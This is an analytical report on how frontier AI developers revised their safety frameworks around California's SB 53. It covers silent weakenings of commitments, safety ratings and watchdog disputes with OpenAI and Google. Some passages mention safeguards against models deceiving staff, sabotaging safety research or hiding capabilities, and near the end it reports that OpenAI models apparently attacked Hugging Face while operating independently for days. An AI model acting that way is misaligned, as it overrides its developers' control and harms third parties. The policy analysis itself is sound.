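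The commitments closest to safety methods were among the hardest to track. On the strict reading, 72 per cent of changes to how a developer runs its tests were silent, compared with 46 per cent of changes to which risks it tests. These groups are small, and Zhu draws no conclusion from the difference.

Long explanations did little to reduce the share of changes that went unmentioned. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision but, on the strict reading, did not mention 58 of the 86 changes. Explanations that listed more separate items tended to omit a smaller share of changes, though with eight revisions the pattern is only suggestive. A redline avoids the problem because it marks every edit. When Zhu tested this on a small Anthropic revision from April 2026, the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose identified only three.

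The justification SB 53 requires can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. Zhu proposes that the law also require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This would take little work and make weakened promises much easier to find, but it would not stop a developer from weakening them.

### Before and after the law took effect

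On the strict reading, the share of material changes that were silent rose from 60 per cent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect to 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. On the lenient reading, it rose from 23 to 35 per cent. Zhu calculated the share of weakenings for all twelve revisions, and it fell from 78 to 72 per cent.

Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions, and the different mix of companies in each group is another reason for caution. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 0.56 to 0.67, while Google DeepMind's fell from 0.75 to 0.48. The other companies in the later group, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, had no earlier revision to compare.

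Anthropic's 2026 revision is also a poor test of SB 53 because it concerned a voluntary policy that the company keeps separate from its legal framework, so the duty to publish a justification may not have applied. The figures rule out a large improvement in how openly developers revise their promises, but they are not enough to determine whether the law made a small difference in either direction.

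### How reliable the coding is

Zhu, the paper's author, was the only human who coded the data. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Three repeat runs with the same model produced some different results, so Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows and had the model recode them without access to the earlier answers. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis being tested and settled the disagreements. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

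These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, because many changes were reclassified from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, so it is safer to quote.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement with Zhu was above 0.9 on whether a change was material and which way it went. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The finding that developers mostly loosened existing promises is therefore firmer than any exact figure for the share of changes they didn't announce. The study also has no comparison group, so banks or airlines might describe their policy revisions just as poorly.

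The study's main limitation is that Zhu measured only the text of published frameworks. OpenAI, for example, may have kept giving outside researchers access after it stopped promising to. Zhu left out system cards, which report what developers did with particular models, so the study cannot show whether developers changed their methods.

### Binding and voluntary documents

Anthropic published a compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company said the framework would satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

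Writing for the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, Gallagher objects that Anthropic's compliance framework is significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. On this view, Anthropic put its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, which the state could not enforce, and left only vague ones in the enforceable framework. Gallagher argued that if the developer with the strongest reputation for safety did this, the rest of the industry would do the same.

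In Anthropic's defence, neither document would have been enforceable under SB 53 before 2026, so even a thin binding framework gives the state something new to enforce. Zhu notes that the company also promised a changelog with its justifications, which the statute does not require. But Anthropic then withdrew the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework. The changelog shows that Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026, but readers cannot compare the texts to find out whether the tiers became stricter.

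Anthropic moved its security audit commitments from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to its binding compliance framework. The old version of the policy called for plans to audit Anthropic's security, which were expected to include independent validation of its risk assessments and attacks by renowned expert testers. In the compliance framework, Anthropic states more briefly that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. This commitment is easier to meet, but Anthropic can now be fined for breaking it.

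OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes the document as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show they comply with European law. OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, it called the older one the "foundation" of its approach, which includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

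OpenAI sets out three capability tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but does not quantify that level. It says it "may" seek input from outside experts on risk assessments or on whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates and helps decide which ones are needed.

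SB 53 does not fully explain this cautious wording, although one would expect it in an enforceable document. OpenAI had already reduced its promise of outside access to a discretionary clause in April 2025, five months before California enacted the law. The separation into two documents is easier to attribute to regulation, because both companies say they wrote the new document to meet legal requirements. The separation changed where they put their promises, and neither company presented it as the start of new safety work.

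### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy linked capability levels to required safeguards. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

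According to the passages that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic still makes a narrower promise. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it will delay development and deployment as needed and require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

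Anthropic said it could not safely meet the higher levels alone. It wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable", and it moved the rest into recommendations for the whole industry. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as telling *TIME* that Anthropic could not make such commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change within Anthropic, defended it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself in advance. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had encouraged that impression. In almost every conversation, he said, they had described the policy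 to him as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to.

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy had created pressure to declare models safe. A developer with looser rules might report its results more honestly, but the same reasoning would justify dropping almost any commitment with serious consequences. The argument would be more persuasive if someone other than the developer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

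SB 53 is unlikely to have caused the change, even though the change came less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic had already designated a separate compliance framework, so keeping the pause commitment in its voluntary policy would probably not have exposed it to a fine for breaking the compliance framework. Competition is a better explanation. The weakening also began earlier. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced one version of the pause promise with a duty to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the replacement in Anthropic's account of that revision.

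SB 53 did not prevent the change either. In December, Anthropic had argued that the law would ensure developers could not quietly abandon these commitments. It then removed its most famous commitment from a document the law apparently did not cover. The company was open about that decision but did not mention some other changes in the revision, including the end of its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

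### Developers that had promised less

If disclosure laws mainly raise the minimum standard, developers whose earlier frameworks had the most gaps should improve the most. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its second, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026, added 57 commitments by Zhu's count, the most of any revision in the study.

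Several of the additions closely resemble SB 53's requirements. Meta now applies its framework to any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, almost exactly the law's threshold. It will give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, explain its redactions, and publish a justification when it modifies the framework. It is also developing a channel for employees to report violations anonymously and receive updates on their reports. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to do most of these things whether or not they include them in their frameworks, so Meta was partly writing its legal duties into its own policy.

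Other additions go further than the law requires. Meta promised to publish a "model spec", a description of how it intends its models to behave, and to test whether they follow it. It also gave some numerical criteria, such as that a model above the lowest risk level should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a biological weapons test, and at least 40 per cent of the time against every attack in a typical set of attempts to defeat its safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may change them, but they are specific enough for outsiders to compare with its published results.

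At the same time, Meta loosened its response to dangerous models. For "critical" risk, the instruction "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for "high" risk, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". But Meta also lowered the threshold for these levels, so more models may reach them. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now a model qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to one.

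Meta disclosed both changes in the framework's changelog. In its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new framework "more rigorous" and did not mention the end of "Stop" and "Do not release".

xAI moved in both directions within six months. Its first draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and a fuller version followed in August. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, the company published xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), in which it declared that it complied with the law and copied out the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Zhu counted five new commitments, three stronger ones and one weaker one.

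The December framework was short but unusually concrete. xAI named the tests it used and set two limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second limit was generous, but Gallagher reports that an xAI model had exceeded it in 2025, a week after the company adopted it.

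xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, contains neither limit and names none of those tests. xAI now promises to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin, without stating what they are. Zhu counted 24 weakened commitments, 10 stronger ones and 10 new ones, and found no published account of the revision. If the changes were material under SB 53, xAI owed the public a justification.

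Unlike Anthropic's pause commitment, xAI's limits were in a document that the company had presented as complying with SB 53. This is the clearest case of a developer removing specific promises that the state could have enforced, and it fits the prediction that developers write vaguer commitments when those commitments are enforceable. xAI may also have removed the limits partly to follow the format of the European code, which it cites for its risk categories.

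Two consecutive sentences in xAI's new text are identical to sentences OpenAI had published a month earlier. In one, each company promises to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI sets out its tiers, but xAI's document has none. xAI may have unpublished tiers, but readers cannot tell what it has promised to review, and the passage looks more like borrowed compliance language than a description of how xAI's staff work.

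### When the legal minimum becomes the standard

A small change by Microsoft shows that a law can also lead a developer to weaken a commitment. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft committed to discussing improvements to the document every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in a changelog quoted by Zhu that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

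SB 53 and the European code both require companies to review their frameworks at least once a year but allow more frequent reviews. Microsoft gave this minimum as its reason for committing to fewer reviews than it had previously promised. Developers rarely name regulation as the reason for a particular change, and this change weakened Microsoft's commitment. The practical effect may be slight, because one careful review can be worth more than two hurried ones.

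The changelog also shows the limits of SB 53's justification duty. Microsoft gave a reason, but someone reading only the changelog could not tell whether the reviews had become more or less frequent.

Not every developer weakened its framework overall. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven, whereas its September 2025 revision weakened more than twice as many as it strengthened. DeepMind's account of the April changes was the most complete of the eight that Zhu measured, but on the strict reading it omitted all six weakenings and two of the ten strengthenings.

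### Which additions brought new methods

xAI's June framework names the widest range of methods. They include "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. But the list closely follows the wording of the European code, and xAI says only that its evaluations "may include" these methods. That is no evidence that its staff have used any of them, and a developer could satisfy the sentence without doing so.

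Anthropic's version 3.0 introduced regular Risk Reports, a safety roadmap and procedures for outside reviewers to examine the reports. The outside review is a more substantial addition because it is a safety method. However, Anthropic put it in its voluntary policy, and SB 53 does not require it. The law may have encouraged it indirectly by drawing attention to third-party assessment, but the documents contain no evidence of this.

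Meta offers the best evidence that new framework text accompanied new safety work. In April 2026, it added loss of control to its framework and published its Muse Spark model's results for that risk in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta's scientists put the model through simulated high-stakes scenarios before release, using PropensityBench, a test developed by researchers at the university and Scale AI. This account comes from outside Meta, though the university had an interest in publicising its own tool.

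Meta may have run similar tests informally before 2026, but its first framework did not cover loss of control. Making these tests part of its formal release decisions is probably a change of method. SB 53 plausibly contributed, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so a framework that left the subject out would have had an obvious gap.

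Meta might have added the tests in 2026 without any legislation. It attributed the changes to its models' growing capabilities and did not mention the law. Muse Spark was considerably more capable than Meta's previous models, and xAI and others had already included loss of control in their frameworks.

Meta soon applied the new rules to a release. In July, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), an updated model reached the "high risk" level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta judged that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. The 2025 framework might have led to the same result, because it also called for mitigations to bring a high-risk model down to moderate, and it defined the levels differently.

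### What the law formalised

In December 2025, Anthropic described SB 53 as formalising practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The company had endorsed the law and had reason to present itself as one of those labs, but the documents mostly support its claim about itself. Anthropic says that much of its compliance framework evolved from what it had done for years. OpenAI likewise says that its legal framework applies relevant parts of its existing approach. SB 53 appears to have led these two companies to write new documents about methods they already used.

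The description fits Meta less well. In the law's first four months, Meta published its first reports of this kind and added loss of control to its framework. This is what one would expect if a disclosure law brings weaker developers closer to the practice of stronger ones, but Meta is only one company and had several other reasons to change.

xAI fits neither pattern. It prepared for the law by promising a little more, then removed its most checkable promises while the law was in force. Anthropic had expected SB 53 to stop developers from abandoning their commitments quietly, yet xAI did so without any published explanation that Zhu could find.

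## Ratings of safety frameworks and whether they raise standards

Few people will compare safety frameworks promise by promise, as Zhu did. Raters do that work for them and publish a score. If customers, staff or legislators pay attention to the scores, low-scoring developers have a reason to improve and the leaders have a reason to stay ahead. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, scored companies' policies against 42 practices from a British government list, hoping to encourage a "race to the top". A summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the index's aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

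### How raters turn text into scores

The simplest way to rate safety frameworks is to count the topics they cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what twelve developers' policies contain. Nine policies cover how often the developer will test its models, and eight include conditions for halting development.

A count does not distinguish a firm promise from a vague one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0 per cent (the framework does not mention it) to 100 per cent (exemplary), and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating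 them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent on these, for an overall score of about 34 per cent.

That was the highest score. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, the median was 18 per cent and Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. On testing frequency, seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less. Unless the frameworks changed between the two exercises, those seven include at least four whose policies METR counted as covering testing frequency.

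A developer that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 per cent. Developers could gain most by copying in governance, where the best answers add up to 75 per cent and the median developer scores 20 per cent. They could adopt the risk committees and internal auditors that banks have long had. In risk analysis the best answers add up to only 39 per cent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. Pressure from a rating could plausibly fix the weaknesses in governance but not those in risk analysis.

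The percentages mean little unless readers know what standard was used. In the Leverhulme exercise, the best company met 82 per cent of the practices on a list written for AI developers. The exercise did not measure companies against nuclear power.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain on a scale from 0 to 4.3, then averaged the six domain scores. Safety frameworks are only one of the domains, which also include information sharing and current harms, a domain that now covers military use.

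Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100, based only on the information they have made public about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models.

### Scores since 2024

Six developers appear in all four editions of the Future of Life Institute's index.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
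| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The low scorers have not caught up. The gap between the average scores of the top three and bottom three developers in the table grew from 0.83 points in December 2024 to 1.37 in July 2026. Meta is the exception, having doubled its score. Eight developers appear in both of the last two editions, one from before SB 53 took effect and one from after, and only Meta improved between them.

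Small changes in score deserve little weight. OpenAI lost 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from C+ to C, though the results chapter of the 2026 report still gives it a C+. The institute had also added two indicators and changed the panel. Experts may expect more as models become more capable, so a flat score could hide some improvement.

Comparing the Future of Life Institute's grades in two domains roughly separates developers' documents from their methods. The safety frameworks domain covers what developers have promised, while the institute describes the risk assessment domain as covering "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". The table shows both grades for the five developers in the index that have published frameworks, taken from the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the 2026 report.

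| Developer | Frameworks, Dec 2024 | Frameworks, Dec 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Risk assessment, Dec 2024 | Risk assessment, Dec 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ | B- | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | D- | C+ | C+ | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | C+ | C | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | F | D+ | C- | D+ | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D+ | D | F | D | D- |

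Converted into points, the grades for frameworks, which are documents, rose by an average of 1.40 between the first edition and the latest, while the grades for risk assessment, which covers testing, rose by only 0.26. Nearly all of the rise in framework grades (1.36 points) came before SB 53 took effect, and about three-quarters of it came by July 2025, soon after the Seoul pledge had prompted Meta and xAI to publish their first frameworks. The average risk assessment grade has fallen since the law took effect.

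These grades are an imperfect guide to developers' methods because the experts see mostly public evidence. A developer that publishes more about tests it already ran will also score higher for risk assessment.

The reports record one change of method, in trials of human uplift (how much a model helps people do something dangerous). The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Anthropic was the only company running such trials for biological risk. By December, Anthropic's latest round of assessments had none. In July 2026 the institute reported that no company had run one on the flagship model it assessed. Anthropic's overall score barely changed as these demanding trials disappeared, though the company may have had other evidence it considered good enough.

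The 2026 reviewers sharply criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral pause commitment, and one thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade for its framework still rose from C+ to B-, because the panel found the rest of the document more detailed than any other developer's.

The average score on the Stanford index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, mainly because Stanford's researchers asked developers for information. Companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is good evidence that a rating can produce fuller documents, but it doesn't show that developers adopted new safety methods. In 2025 the average fell to 40, partly because the researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while the largest AI developers clustered in the middle. The researchers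 suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, also publishes ratings, but they are a poor guide to whether companies have improved. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes the first version, which graded companies out of 5 and found none close to "strong" risk management. Chow (2024) reported those results to a wider audience in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. SaferAI later switched to percentages and stopped giving credit for research papers and system cards, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

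### Whether raters agree

ESG rating agencies disagree a great deal. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six of them and found correlations between their ratings of 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. More than half of the divergence arose because agencies measured the same thing differently. Most of the rest arose because they chose to measure different things, and very little came from how they weighted them.

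AI safety raters all rank Anthropic first but differ on the order of the next four companies. The table also includes AI Lab Watch (2025), an independent scorecard that gives the most weight to risk assessment and to preventing models from scheming against their developers.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, both 2025 editions | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
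| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |
| xAI | 4th | 5th | 5th |
| Meta | 5th | 4th | 3rd |

The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.7. The differences in rank are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 6, which gives 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7. AI Lab Watch has a correlation of 0.8 with the Future of Life Institute and 0.7 with Stelling and colleagues. With only five developers, correlations this high could easily arise by chance. The raters are also not independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's records for safety research.

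The scores for Google DeepMind and Meta show why the rankings diverge. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20 and 21 per cent respectively. Google DeepMind publishes more safety research and better model reports, which AI Lab Watch counts. Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks, where Meta had made more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind had relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Neither rater is wrong, but a customer choosing between the two companies would get different advice from each, and each company can cite the rating that ranks it higher.

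### Whether developers respond to a bad score

Companies outside AI sometimes raise their standards after receiving poor ratings. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred American companies after an agency advising socially minded investors expanded its environmental ratings to cover more firms. Companies with poor ratings then cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was stronger in heavily regulated industries and where improvement was cheap.

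The emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, so they share the weaknesses of self-reported data. A factory's rating also depended partly on its pollution, whereas a developer can improve its framework score by editing the framework.

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that a rating led it to adopt a safety method. The closest case concerns whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs in full, as OpenAI had done. By December, according to the institute's staff, Anthropic had promised to do so, and by the 2026 edition of the ratings it had published its policy. The timing is consistent with a response to the rating, but SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect in the same period, and the other three companies received the same advice and had still not published theirs. OpenAI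 had published its policy only after journalists exposed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

Some developers have also changed whether they answer the institute's survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering in the winter 2025 edition. In 2026, Meta answered for the first time and its score rose, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell sharply. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers supply evidence for others, so some of Meta's rise and xAI's fall may reflect how much they told the institute. The fuller framework Meta had published in April and the large gaps reviewers found in xAI's testing also contributed.

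Few people, if any, seem to act on the scores in a way that would cost a developer money. Journalists cover the scores but tend to report the industry's failings more than the ranking. Fortune (2025) focused on the lack of plans for controlling superintelligence, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) on weakened commitments. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned business customers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

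Staff and legislators are more promising audiences for ratings. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public evaluation most when it affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Skilled researchers can choose between employers, and some care a lot about safety. Legislators can use an industry-wide gap as an argument for new rules, although the rating would then raise standards through law rather than competition.

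### The race to the top

If developers were racing to the top, good practices should spread. They seem to spread slowly, since a framework combining the best existing practices would score 54 per cent, while the best developer scores 34 per cent. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria, so the leaders have plenty to copy. However, these smaller rivals may find it easier to make ambitious promises because fewer people press them to deliver.

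Standards have fallen on one important commitment, the promise to pause. The 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned it. Several frameworks also tie a developer's standards to those of its competitors, for example by letting it relax safeguards if a rival has released a similar model without them. If one developer lowers its standards, the others may then lower theirs without breaking a promise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. That is a reasonable concern, but it implies that competition influences developers more than reputation does.

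Meta's rise is the strongest evidence for the opposite view. It went from last of six companies to fourth of nine, and reviewers noted that it had done more internal and external evaluations and written a better framework. But its risk assessment grade was D+ in both 2024 and 2026.

### Scoring promises

A rater that scores frameworks has to take them at face value. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a developer that breaks its promises and underrate one that does good work without describing it. In July 2025, for instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies uneven in keeping earlier voluntary commitments, with the best results on measures such as watermarking and the worst on securing model weights.

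The criteria also give more credit for having a process than for its quality. A developer can earn marks for setting a capability threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

Developers can tailor what they publish to a rater's criteria, and raters sometimes help them. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", many of which consisted of publishing something. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 then came third of twelve in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, scoring 90 per cent for both its risk committee and its commitment to outside audits. Stelling and colleagues disclosed the connection. The advice may have led to real improvements, but we can't tell from the score whether it did.

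Raters give lower scores to promises worded with "may", which counteracts the incentive that SB 53 gives developers to write vaguer promises. But this doesn't work if a developer has a separate compliance framework that raters don't score. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive, so the top score in their assessment went to promises that California probably cannot enforce. Rating compliance frameworks separately would make it harder for developers to be ambitious in one document and vague in the other.

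### What mandatory publication gives raters

So far the laws have given raters less new evidence than one might expect. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed began as voluntary documents. In June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had still not published a framework, though the law may not cover them.

The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but thought the documents had "weak teeth". SB 53 should also help raters. A large developer now risks a fine if it skips the kind of report that xAI omitted for Grok 4, and it must justify material changes to its framework. Stelling and colleagues had complained that, without such explanations, outsiders could not tell a sensible revision from a weakening of commitments.

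The institute still depends on its voluntary survey for much of what the laws leave private, including how developers test models before using them internally. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use. It said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Raters cannot see the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California.

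## Watchdog complaints and lawsuits over published commitments

Raters mostly take developers' promises at face value, but watchdog groups compare those promises with what developers do afterward, and prosecutors can bring court cases based on the comparison. Both happened in 2026, which gives some direct evidence on whether scrutiny and litigation change safety methods or only the wording of promises.

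### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model working against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release, and alleged that the company had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

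Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own system card. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Outsiders found the discrepancy within days, so up to that point disclosure worked as its supporters hope.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy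 in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Critics disputed both halves of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

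A high benchmark score does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods. But OpenAI left out safeguards on the grounds that the model appeared to lack this ability, which OpenAI could not reliably measure. That uncertainty was arguably a reason to include them. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI did clarify the commitment, by explaining in a system card how it understood the existing words. SB 53's duty to justify framework changes may not cover such an explanation. If the explanation narrowed the commitment, it did so without changing the framework's text, so Zhu's method of comparing successive versions would not detect the weakening.

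The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling followed. OpenAI did not announce that it had added the disputed safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the only visible change was in how the company explained its wording.

The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said in February was missing, and asked where the safeguards were now.

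Johnston, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also thought the models might have reached the framework's "critical" level. OpenAI had promised to stop developing any model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston accepted that the wording left room for argument, because one test for the level refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were at the critical level. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

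The July attack suggests that the Midas Project's February complaint concerned an important safeguard rather than a technicality, though it does not prove the complaint was right, because it involved different models. OpenAI had five months of warning, including national press coverage and the threat of a fine, but its protections were apparently still inadequate.

### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

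On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to carry out a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether the company had published one.

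A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done additional safety evaluations, which supported the decision to launch. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

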